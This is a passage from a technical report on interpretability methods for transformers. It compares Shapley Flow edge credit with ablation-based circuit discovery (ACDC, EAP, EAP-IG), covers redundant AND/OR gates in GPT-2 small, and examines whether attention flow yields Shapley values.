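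We could keep the full graph and sample single paths. Sampling whole orderings doesn't help, because each one contains every path. Depth-first search updates everything below a branch before leaving it, so reconstructing the network's state just before a chosen path arrives takes a few dozen runs at most. But the important paths may be extremely rare. If 1,000 paths carried most of the change, a uniform sample of a million paths would have about a one in 100 million chance of including any of them. A sampler that favoured strong edges would do better, but we would first have to estimate which edges are strong.

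### Replacement models with linear edges

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the interactions by changing the network. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of units called features, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they also hold the attention patterns and the σ of each normalisation step at their original values. An error node supplies any difference between the features' reconstruction and the original MLP output.

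The resulting attribution graph has active features, input tokens and error nodes feeding one another and the output. An edge from s to t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activity of s and w is a fixed weight for that prompt. The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges, so each edge adds the same amount whichever others are on. At this step there is no interaction to divide, and every order gives the same credit. Interactions can still arise further along, because a feature becomes active only if its input passes a threshold.

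Linear edges also make it unnecessary to list the paths. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

which takes a single matrix inversion. The rescaling has an effect much like flow conservation, since each node passes all its influence back to its inputs. In the four-node network, A and B deliver equal amounts to Y, so each has a share of 1/2. The influence on Y is then 1 for x, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for A, and 1/2 for B. Multiplied by the total change of 4, these are Shapley Flow's node credits of 4, 4 and 2. The match depends on the two routes being equally important, because the shares take no account of how inputs combine, and absolute values hide whether an edge raises or lowers the output.

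*ADAG* (2026) builds attribution graphs from a model's own neurons, without training new features. It linearises the model so that, at any layer, the residual-stream activations multiplied by the output's derivatives with respect to them sum to the output score. This resembles Shapley Flow's efficiency axiom, since each layer is a kind of cut through the graph. However, the sum in *ADAG* is the output score on one prompt, whereas the Shapley rules in this report divide the change in output between two prompts.

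The main question about a replacement model is whether it works the way the original does. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced the original's most likely next token on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. Error nodes make the output match exactly by supplying whatever the transcoder misses, but the graph doesn't explain where their values come from. Intervention tests were more encouraging. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature in the original model and measured the effect on another, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the first feature's influence on the second in the graph. But the replacement's response to a disturbance diverged further from the original's with each layer the disturbance passed through.

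The replacement can also change the paths. A cross-layer feature writes to many later layers, so it can merge steps that the original model carries out in sequence. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Such merging makes the graph easier to read, but it also changes credit under the flow methods. Researchers then group similar features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

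Holding the attention patterns fixed has a larger drawback. In the usual GPT-2 small graph, two thirds of the edges into heads go to queries and keys. These 20,880 edges make up 64% of the whole graph, and none can have any effect if the attention patterns never change. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The attribution graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

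Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) add the missing part in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Before its final scaling, an attention score is a product of a query and a key, so they expand it into a sum with one term for each pair of features. For "Sally", the important pairs included features for names of aunts and uncles on both the query and key sides. Suppressing those features on the key side made the model predict other typical names for aunts.

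They also needed to know which heads carried each edge, but the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore put features at every layer, so that no edge passes through heads in more than one layer, although several heads in the same layer can still carry the same edge. The drawback is that edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

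Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all the heads to change the prediction. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts attending to it instead, an effect that fixed attention patterns would hide. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they could change the prediction by altering fewer than half as many heads.

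## When edge credit agrees with edge ablation

Researchers who look for circuits usually score each edge by how much the output changes when they ablate it, and keep the highest-scoring edges. They rarely divide credit among edges. On graphs with two paths, we can work out exactly how the ablation scores relate to the credit from Shapley Flow.

### How circuit discovery scores edges

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the one-at-a-time pruning algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from the output. It removes an edge if

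D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Here G is the full network, H is what remains of it so far, and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. Each test requires another run of the network, so the search is slow for a model with tens of thousands of edges.

ACDC doesn't restore edges it has removed, so its result can depend on their accumulated effect. Suppose we run ACDC on the four-node network and use the drop in Y instead of the KL divergence. Ablating B→Y lowers Y by 3, so if τ is below 3, ACDC keeps this edge and all the others. If τ is 3.5, it removes B→Y, and removing A→Y then lowers Y by only 1 more. ACDC eventually removes every edge, although the total drop of 4 is above the threshold.

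Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid the separate runs by estimating the effect of each ablation from gradients. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from u to v the score

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, and L is the quantity to explain. The gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, and the researcher keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

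This estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as at the clean input. Syed and colleagues checked the assumption on a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects, and the line of best fit suggested that EAP overstated the effects by a factor of about two. EAP also fails completely if the gradient at the clean input is zero. This always happens when the metric is the KL divergence from the original output, because that divergence is at its minimum on the clean run.

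Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem in 2024 by combining EAP with integrated gradients. EAP-IG keeps the difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ but averages the gradient over m points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean input embeddings. They use m = 5, so in theory the method takes about five times as long as EAP. It also works with the KL divergence, because the gradient of the KL divergence is generally not zero at the intermediate points.

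The next table compares these scores on the four-node network. "Restoration" means running the network on the corrupted input with one edge carrying its clean value. All scores are signed so that they are positive when an edge raises Y, and the EAP-IG column uses the exact average gradient.

| Edge | Removal | Restoration | EAP | EAP-IG | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x→A | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
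| A→B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A→Y | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B→Y | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

EAP matches the removal score for three of the edges because Y is linear in A when B is fixed, and linear in B when A is fixed. Along x→A, A and B change together, and EAP gives 6, which is more than the total change in Y. For A→Y, the gradient is 1 at the corrupted input and 3 at the clean one, and EAP-IG averages these to 2. With five points, it gives 2.2 because the points include the clean input but not the corrupted one.

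EAP-IG agrees with Shapley Flow on every edge here, but not in all networks. For example, they disagree on a single path x→A→Y with A = x² and Y = A², where x goes from 0 to 1. Both edges carry the whole change of 1, and Shapley Flow gives 1 to each. EAP-IG gives 1 to x→A but only 2/3 to A→Y, because equal steps in x produce unequal steps in A. Integrated gradients guarantees that the scores on the edges leaving the input add up to the total change, but not that the scores across later cuts do. *MIB* includes a variant that interpolates a layer's activations instead of the network's inputs. This variant would give A→Y the full 1, but it needs a separate calculation for each layer.

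The four-node network may also help explain a puzzling result in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores correlated with measured ablation effects at above 0.8 on six tasks, and that EAP's correlation was always lower. Yet EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of the full set of edges was closer to the ranking from real ablation. EAP-IG measures an average over states between the two inputs, so it need not equal the effect of removing an edge from the clean run. In the table, EAP is exact for three removals and EAP-IG for only one.

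These methods date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still rely on them. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides a software library with thirteen discovery methods and recommends EAP-IG as the default. The alternatives include ACDC and a method that learns a mask over the model's components. EAP-GP, a newer variant, replaces EAP-IG's straight line between the inputs with a path that follows the model's gradients, which requires about twice as much compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP and EAP-IG to score whole components.

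In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe replacing clean activations with corrupted ones as the dominant approach, but object that the resulting circuit depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. They instead look for directions that parameter gradients share across paraphrases of a prompt, which requires no corrupted prompt. But their method ranks heads and MLP matrices, and it doesn't measure a change between two inputs that could be divided among edges.

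### Necessary edges and sufficient edges

Removal and restoration often give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda, who call them noising and denoising, explain that removal tests whether something is necessary for the model's behaviour, while restoration tests whether it is sufficient. In the four-node network, A→Y scores 3 under removal and 1 under restoration.

If a graph has two paths, restoring a path shows what it adds when it joins first, and removing it shows what it adds when it joins last. Shapley Flow averages the two orders, so

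credit = (removal + restoration) / 2

For A→Y this is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The two scores differ by 3 − 1 = 2, which is the interaction between the paths.

In a linear graph, the paths don't interact. If Y = A + B, each path adds 1 regardless of which joins first, so its removal effect, restoration effect and Shapley credit are all 1. EAP and EAP-IG also give 1, because the gradient is constant. The same is true for any number of paths.

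However, the averaging formula holds only for two paths. Suppose three separate paths lead from the input to a node that outputs 1 when at least two of them are on. Removing one path from the clean run leaves the output at 1, and restoring one in the corrupted run leaves it at 0, so every path scores 0 on both tests. Shapley Flow gives each path 1/3, because the output changes from 0 to 1 when the second path is turned on, and each path is second in a third of the possible orders.

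### AND and OR

With the same four nodes, we can change the output node to compute a logical AND or OR of A and B. The total change in Y is then 1.

| Output node | Removing either path costs | Restoring either path gains | Credit per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared example, A + B + 2AB | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| AND, AB | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR, A + B − AB | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Shapley Flow gives each path 1/2 whether both paths are necessary (AND) or either is sufficient (OR). It therefore finds all the edges but can't distinguish the two mechanisms, so the credits alone don't show whether ablating A→Y would destroy the behaviour or leave it intact.

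Circuit discovery normally uses removal, so OR gates are its hardest case. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with an OR gate in which two heads feed an MLP. As expected, ACDC kept only one of the heads.

EAP misses both inputs to the OR gate in that transformer. The gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the two inputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. On the clean input, s = 2 and the gradient is 0. EAP-IG does better because the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from s = 0 to s = 2, so each path gets 1/2. For an AND gate, ReLU(s − 1), the gradient is 1 for the second half, and each path again gets 1/2. With five points, the scores would be 0.4 for OR and 0.6 for AND, but only because of where the points lie. The exact version of EAP-IG, like Shapley Flow, therefore cannot distinguish OR from AND.

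Real networks contain imperfect OR gates. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when another head stops working, and quote an estimate that they restore about 0.7 of the lost effect. Ablating the original head then removes only 0.3 of its normal contribution. If we treat the original head and the backup as two players, where any coalition containing the original is worth 1 and the backup alone is worth 0.7, the original's Shapley value is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65.

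### Sorting the edges of GPT-2 small

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, identify gates in a trained model by comparing removal with restoration. They run a discovery method twice, once by removing edges from the clean run and once by restoring them in the corrupted run, and keep about the same number of edges each time. They label an edge AND if only removal finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER (their name for inputs whose effects add up) if both do.

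The labels depend on the researcher's cutoff. In the four-node network, A→Y scores 3 for removal and 1 for restoration. With a cutoff of 2, only the removal score exceeds the cutoff, so the edge is labeled AND. With a cutoff of 0.5, both scores exceed it, so the label becomes ADDER. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of error was smallest when the two circuits had nearly equal numbers of edges, with ratios between 1.03 and 1.12.

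They tested the approach on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and the edge pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a later year, and choosing a reflexive pronoun that agrees with the subject. To check the labels on the first task, they ablated one or two edges into the same receiving node. The table gives the remaining effect on the output, measured by KL divergence.

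| Gate | Both edges intact | One edge ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

These numbers closely match the three ideal gates. Some of the match follows from the labels, since an edge can be labelled OR only if removing it alone has little effect. The new evidence for the OR gates is that removing both edges eliminates the effect. If we treat the two edges as players and compute Shapley values from the table, the AND edges get 0.24 and 0.26 and the OR edges get 0.14 each. Each edge gets about half of its gate's effect, as in the small examples, and the credits don't show which kind of gate it is.

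The connected heads' jobs provide more independent evidence, because an earlier study of the same task had identified those jobs. Chen and colleagues found that AND gates usually combine heads with different jobs. For example, an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern, needs input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and a head that looks at the previous token. OR gates almost always combine heads with the same job, such as several induction heads that feed one later head. We would expect this if OR gates connect backups.

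Combining the two tests finds both kinds of edge in one search. In EAP, this means adding the gradients from the clean and corrupted inputs. For A→Y in the four-node network, the sum is 3 + 1 = 4, twice the Shapley Flow credit. With two paths, the removal and restoration effects always add up to twice the credit, so ranking edges by this sum gives the same order as ranking them by credit. The gate labels require keeping the two tests separate.

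The combined search should find more of the edges that matter. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing each circuit from the network and measuring how accurately the rest still did the task. Lower accuracy means the circuit missed fewer of these edges. The table shows the results for indirect object identification with circuits of 500 edges.

| Discovery method | Removal only | Restoration only | Combined |
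|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| EAP | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Edge pruning | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

EAP improved the most, as expected, because it misses OR gates entirely. ACDC hardly changed. Restoration alone did nearly as well as the combined search on this measure, but its circuits were less faithful because it misses inputs to AND gates. Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as those from removal. All these results come from one small model, although *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since adopted the same gates and the combined search.

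The combined search also gave more consistent results. When Chen and colleagues repeated edge pruning with different random seeds, pairs of 1,000-edge circuits differed by about 90 fewer edges on average with the combined search than with removal alone. For ACDC, the reduction was about 22 edges. Removal alone can keep a different input to an OR gate each time, so equally faithful circuits can contain different edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits made of heads and MLP blocks as non-unique in general, and leaves open whether circuits made of finer-grained features are too.

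*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure that redundancy may also explain. When EAP keeps only about 6% of GPT-2 small's edges, it misses some of the S-inhibition heads, which stop the model from repeating the subject's name in indirect object identification. Gu and colleagues attribute the low scores to cooperation between the heads. But if several heads were all necessary, as in an AND gate, removing any one of them would have a large effect. Low scores fit an OR gate better, and Chen and colleagues found OR gates in which several S-inhibition heads feed the same backup head.

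Gu and colleagues recovered the heads by using EAP only to discard the weakest edges and then running edge pruning on the rest. This took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for edge pruning alone, and the circuits were about as faithful.

### Paths that cancel

Now suppose the output node computes Y = A − B. Y is 0 on both inputs, so the total change is 0. In either order, the path x→A→Y adds 1 and x→A→B→Y subtracts 1, so Shapley Flow gives them credits of +1 and −1. The edge x→A lies on both paths, so by flow conservation its credit is their sum, 0.

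Edge ablation gives the same result. Removing x→A leaves Y at 0, and the two gradients that EAP combines at A are 1 and −1. If we run ACDC with the absolute change in Y and a threshold below 1, it removes x→A but keeps A→B, A→Y and B→Y, which then carry no signal.

The output didn't change, so 0 is the correct credit for x→A's share of the change, but all the effects of A and B still come through x→A. To measure how much passes through an edge, we could add up the absolute values of its path credits, which gives x→A a score of 2, but the scores would no longer add up to the change in output. The same choice between signed and absolute values came up with effects at different token positions.

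Cancellation also makes it risky to keep only the paths that raise the output. Add a component C with the path x→C→Y, so that Y = A − B + C and the total change is 1. If we keep only the paths with positive credit, x→A→Y and x→C→Y, the output is 2, twice the full network's. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score to avoid discarding components that work against the correct answer. Such components are still hard to find. On the indirect object identification task, Conmy and colleagues recovered the known negative heads only when they used the KL divergence with very small thresholds.

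Effects can cancel across orders as well as across paths. If Y is the XOR of A and B, each path adds 1 when it joins first and subtracts 1 when it joins second, so both get a credit of 0. Shapley Flow therefore misses these edges, while single-edge tests detect them because removing or restoring either one changes Y. The tests still mislabel the gate as ADDER, because removal and restoration both detect each edge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify XOR gates.

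### Dividing a total and finding a circuit

These disagreements arise because credits divide a change in the output, while a circuit has to reproduce the behaviour by itself. The credit inside a subgraph therefore doesn't measure how much of the output that subgraph can produce.

With ten parallel paths into an AND gate, each path gets 1/10 of the credit. Nine of them together have 90% of the credit but produce no output without the tenth. If the gate is an OR, each path still gets 1/10, but any one of them produces the full output alone.

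Chen and colleagues find that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. Shapley Flow gives the inputs of a symmetric gate equal credit, so a researcher can't tell from the credit which inputs to leave out.

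Redundancy can even put the wrong edge at the top of the ranking. Suppose ten paths lead to an OR gate that adds 1 to the output, and a separate path adds 0.15. The separate path ranks first with a credit of 0.15, and the other ten get 0.1 each. Keeping only the top-ranked path would recover 0.15 of the total 1.15, while keeping any one path into the OR gate would recover 1.

Ranking paths by credit works if their effects simply add up and none is negative. The k paths with the largest credits then produce the largest output that any k paths can, and ranking by removal or restoration gives the same result.

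If the paths interact, ranking can still find every edge that matters, under two stricter conditions. First, turning on another path must never lower the output. An edge that raises the output in at least one permitted order then gets positive credit, since no negative contribution can cancel it. Second, there must be a clear gap between the credits of these edges and the small credits that normalisation gives to many others. A threshold inside the gap keeps all the inputs to the AND and OR gates. The resulting circuit is faithful and includes the backups, but it isn't the smallest possible. We could remove the redundant edges by running ACDC on what remains, much as Syed and colleagues suggest doing after EAP.

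A threshold on single edges can also disconnect the circuit. Suppose a node receives credit of 0.1 along each of ten edges and passes on the total of 1 along a single edge. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the outgoing edge and remove all ten incoming edges. This could easily happen in a transformer, where each component reads from all the earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues observed a similar failure with EAP on subject–verb agreement. When they selected circuits of 100 and 200 edges and discarded every component left without an input or an output, nothing remained. Ranking whole paths would avoid this, because each path connects the input to the output, but a transformer has too many paths to list.

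## Experiments that compare Shapley credit with transformer circuits

The agreements and disagreements in the previous section come mostly from graphs with a handful of nodes. To test them on a transformer, someone would have to compute Shapley Flow, asymmetric, causal or Owen values on its component graph and compare the result with a circuit. As far as a limited search of preprints shows, nobody has published such an experiment. (The search was thinnest for asymmetric and causal values, so a study of those could exist.)

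The amount of computation the flow methods need explains only part of this gap, since they are practical on a graph of GPT-2 small with one node per layer. The closest experiments compute Shapley values inside a single attention head, examine coalitions of a few heads, treat attention weights as capacities in a flow network, or score whole paths without averaging over orders.

### What counts as a right answer

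The clearest test uses a model whose circuit is known in advance. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the program determines which edges matter. Bhaskar and colleagues tried their edge pruning method on two Tracr models and recovered both circuits exactly. Shapley Flow should do well at ruling out irrelevant edges, because in a compiled model without normalisation, its dummy edge axiom requires exactly zero credit for every edge whose signal has no effect on the receiving component. But a compiler is unlikely to add backup heads, so this test would reveal little about redundancy, where Shapley credit and ablation disagree most.

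Researchers can also compare a method's output with a circuit worked out by hand. They usually choose the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification, a task in which the model must end a sentence with the right name. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, describe this circuit as 26 attention heads in seven functional groups. The original analysts found its edges by replacing activations and measuring the effect, using four forward passes per edge. A method that ranks edges differently from ablation may therefore score badly against this circuit only because it measures something different.

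MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, needs no known circuit because it measures faithfulness. A method first gives every edge or component a score. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from the top 0.1% of the parts to all of them, and sets everything outside each circuit to its corrupted value. Let m(k) be the score the model gives the correct token minus the score of the token that the corrupted prompt calls for, with k parts in the circuit. Then

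faithfulness(k) = [m(k) − m(0)] / [m(all) − m(0)]

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, with the proportion of parts in the circuit on the horizontal axis. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a constant 1. A good method has a high CPR and a low CMD.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out two flaws in CPR. First, large circuits dominate the area, since circuits with more than half of the parts take up half of the horizontal axis. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, because its faithfulness climbs from about 0 to 1 over that half. Second, faithfulness has no upper limit. A circuit that leaves out parts that work against the correct answer can favour that answer more strongly than the whole network does. This is why the two positive paths of the network Y = A − B + C in the previous section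 have a faithfulness of 2.

A CPR above 1 always means that some of the circuits exaggerate the model's preference, because the area under the curve can exceed 1 only if the curve itself rises above 1. CMD penalises exaggeration, and so does the measure in *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to prune GPT-2 small's edges. That measure uses the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, scaled so that an empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

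### Query, key and value as players

The method by Saurez and colleagues comes closest to combining Shapley values with a circuit score. It is mostly geometric, but uses Shapley values for one step in scoring edges. To study the choice between "Paris" and "Rome", they pass each word through the model separately and use the difference between the two final-layer vectors as a target direction. They then run the clean and corrupted prompts and measure how far the change in each component's output points in that direction. This number, S, is the component's direct importance.

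An edge's score also depends on how much the sender contributes to what the receiver reads. For each head j, the method finds the directions that matter for the head's query, key and value. The ratio R(i→j) is the share of the change along one of these directions that comes from an earlier component i. Each head has one such ratio per channel for every earlier component, and the ratios within a channel add up to 1.

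The Shapley values determine how much weight each channel gets. For each of the eight coalitions of clean channels, the value function is the importance of the head's output. The query's Shapley value is

φ(Q) = ⅓[S(Q) − S(∅)] + ⅙[S(QK) − S(K)] + ⅙[S(QV) − S(V)] + ⅓[S(QKV) − S(KV)]

Each weight is the fraction of the six orders in which the query joins at a given position: first, after only the key, after only the value, or last.

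Suppose a head finds the right name only if both its query and its key are clean, and the value it copies is the same on both prompts. Its importance is then 1 with Q and K on and 0 otherwise. The query and key each get 1/2 and the value gets 0. The three shares weight the incoming edges:

E(i→j) = Sⱼ × [φ(Q) × R_Q(i→j) + φ(K) × R_K(i→j) + φ(V) × R_V(i→j)]

If component i supplies 40% of the query's signal and 10% of the key's, its edge gets a score of ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25. An edge into an MLP block needs no Shapley step, because the block has only one input.

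The method then works backwards through the layers, so that a component also gets credit for what it contributes through later ones. The printed algorithm scales this credit incorrectly, because the edge score already includes the receiver's total importance and the algorithm multiplies by it again before adding the result to the sender's total. In a linear version of the four-node network, with B = A and Y = 2A + 2B, the change to explain is 4. A's total should be 2 directly plus 2 through B, but the printed rule gives 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. The paper's code may not do this.

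The experiments tested the method on four models, using the benchmark's prompts for indirect object identification. The table gives the distance between each circuit and the full model it came from (CMD), where lower is better.

| Model | EAP | EAP-IG | Geometric method with Shapley weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
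| OPT-1.3B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The method performs close to EAP on three of the models and never beats EAP-IG. It needs no gradients. Saurez and colleagues say they were not trying to build the best circuit finder, and they attribute part of the gap to simplifications such as looking only at the final token position and ignoring normalisation.

These scores don't show whether the Shapley weights help, because the paper reports no second run with different weights, such as one third for each channel. The weights also have limited influence on the ranking, since they can move all of a head's query edges up or down relative to its key edges but can't change the order of two edges into the same query.

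Comparing the shares with the heads' known roles gives more direct evidence. Name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, get most of their credit through the query. This fits the hand analysis, in which the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers by changing their queries. The S-inhibition heads get most of their credit through the key. However, the evidence is a diagram in which heads with similar roles lie close together, and it doesn't measure how well the shares predict the roles.

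### Coalitions of heads

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* considers whole heads as players. Its experiment on ten heads from the name task covers every coalition, which would be enough to calculate exact Shapley values, but the paper argues for replacing the single score with three. For each head, it finds the smallest gain the head brings to any coalition, the gain it brings by itself, and the largest gain it brings to any coalition. The scores are then

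unique = smallest gain
redundant = gain alone − smallest gain
synergistic = largest gain − gain alone

The paper measures gains as reductions in prediction error. If we use the change in output instead, we can apply the same scores to the two paths in the small networks of the previous section.

| Output node | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, A + B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
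| Shared example, A + B + 2AB | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows have the same Shapley value but different profiles. In GPT-2 small, the three scores distinguished redundant backup heads from heads that work together. One head in layer 9 had a negative unique score, meaning switching it on made the prediction worse in at least one coalition. A Shapley value would average this loss with the head's gains in other coalitions.

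These scores give more detail, but they no longer divide a total among the heads. They also depend on the most extreme coalitions, which a sample can easily miss. If the sample leaves out the worst coalition for a head, that head's unique score comes out too high. The ten-head experiment avoids this problem. Because the scores apply to heads, they don't identify which edges connect the backups.

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) uses the Shapley value's name for a score that is further removed from a circuit. It defines a coalition's value as the joint entropy of the positions its heads attend to most. This value measures how varied the heads' attention is and is calculated without the model's output. A head's score is its own entropy plus half the information it shares with each other head in its layer.

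The second term of that score has the wrong sign, so the score is not the truncated Shapley value it is meant to be. Overlap between heads lowers their joint entropy, so shared information should reduce their scores. Suppose two heads always attend to the same position and each has an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint entropy is also 1 bit, so the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. Bouchaffra's formula gives 1.5 to each, more than the 1 it would give an independent head with the same entropy. Pruning the heads with the lowest scores would therefore remove the independent head and keep both copies.

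Bouchaffra tests these scores only by pruning and doesn't compare them with a circuit. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on maths problems from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. Random removal sometimes did better when 12% of the heads or fewer were removed.

### Attention flow

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention flow in 2020 as a way to trace which input tokens influence a transformer. Their graph has a node for every token at every layer. An edge's capacity is the attention weight from one token to another, averaged over the layer's heads. An algorithm then finds the maximum flow, the largest amount that could pass through the graph without exceeding any edge's capacity. A token's score is the flow through its node.

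Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention flow scores are Shapley values if all the players are in the same layer. They define v(S) as the flow that passes through the players in S. Since they compute the maximum flow only once, on the whole graph, adding token i to any coalition adds the same amount, the flow through i. The Shapley value of i is the average of these marginal contributions, so it also equals the flow through i.

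The players can't come from different layers, because the same flow would pass through several of them and the credits would add up to more than the total. Node credits under Shapley Flow have the same property. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that neither raw attention weights nor the effects of removing one player at a time can be Shapley values, except in degenerate cases.

*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) disputes a step in the proof. That step assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged, but tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. In the paper's example, two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third node, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone would fill that capacity, so adding the second does not increase the flow, just as turning on a second input does not change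 the output of an OR gate.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum flow | 0.5 | 0 |
| Another maximum flow | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value, recomputing the flow for each coalition | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Separate maximum flow for each token | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row violates symmetry because the tokens are interchangeable but get different credit. An algorithm that only finds a maximum flow could return that row.

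Metzger and colleagues use the rule in the last row. They compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a coalition's value as the sum of its members' flows. This makes the scores Shapley values, a correspondence they call trivial. Any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of a game in which each coalition's value is the sum of its members' numbers. In the example, the credits add up to 1, although the network can pass on only 0.5.

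The first two rows also illustrate a problem that *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) raises. A network can have many maximum flows, so the 2021 definition doesn't determine the credits. The paper sets up the same flow problem in two equivalent ways, with the edges reversed in one. The resulting flows differed for every combination of token count and layer count it tested.

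The paper adds a small penalty that keeps the flow on each edge away from both zero and the edge's capacity. The penalised problem has exactly one solution, which gives each token 0.25 in the symmetric example. The paper describes the new scores as Shapley values, but its proof again assumes that blocking one token doesn't affect the others, so it covers only the game in which contributions add up.

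The difference appears when the tokens are not interchangeable. Suppose token 2 can send only 0.2 and everything else stays the same. If we recompute the maximum flow for each coalition, token 1 alone is worth 0.5, token 2 alone is worth 0.2, and the pair is worth 0.5, so the Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.1. If we instead apply the penalty to these edges and shrink it towards zero, the flows approach 0.375 and 0.125. The penalty makes the answer unique, but it doesn't produce the Shapley value of the game in which tokens compete.

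Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested their scores by masking the highest-ranked tokens in a text and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On film-review sentences, the average fall was 0.371 when the capacities were attention weights alone, compared with 0.382 for Kernel SHAP. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients increased the average fall to 0.427. The gradients add information about the output that attention weights lack, and they seem to account for most of the improvement. The test concerns input tokens, so it doesn't show whether the flow follows a circuit.

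*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) still cites the 2021 work as showing that attention flows are Shapley values.

Even a correct Shapley value for this game would divide a quantity of attention, and attention weights are not causal effects. A weight determines how much of a token's value vector a head copies, but the effect also depends on what the vector contains. If the content is the same on the clean and corrupted inputs, the head can attend to that token with a weight of 0.9 without contributing to the change in output. Later components may also not use the head's output, or may use it to lower the score of the correct answer. The flow network can't represent that last case, because capacities can't be negative, and it also leaves out what the MLP blocks do.

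*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes early ablation studies in which removing some prominent heads had a negligible effect. It concludes that attention weights cannot establish causality without an intervention. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly acknowledge that total flow may reflect the model's confidence, but not whether its prediction is correct.

### Scoring whole paths without averaging

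Isolating Path Effects (IPE), the method of Brunello and colleagues, does intervene on the model. It starts from the clean run and replaces the message along one path, while everything outside the path keeps its clean value. For a path that starts at a and passes through b and c, the changes are

Δa = a′ − a
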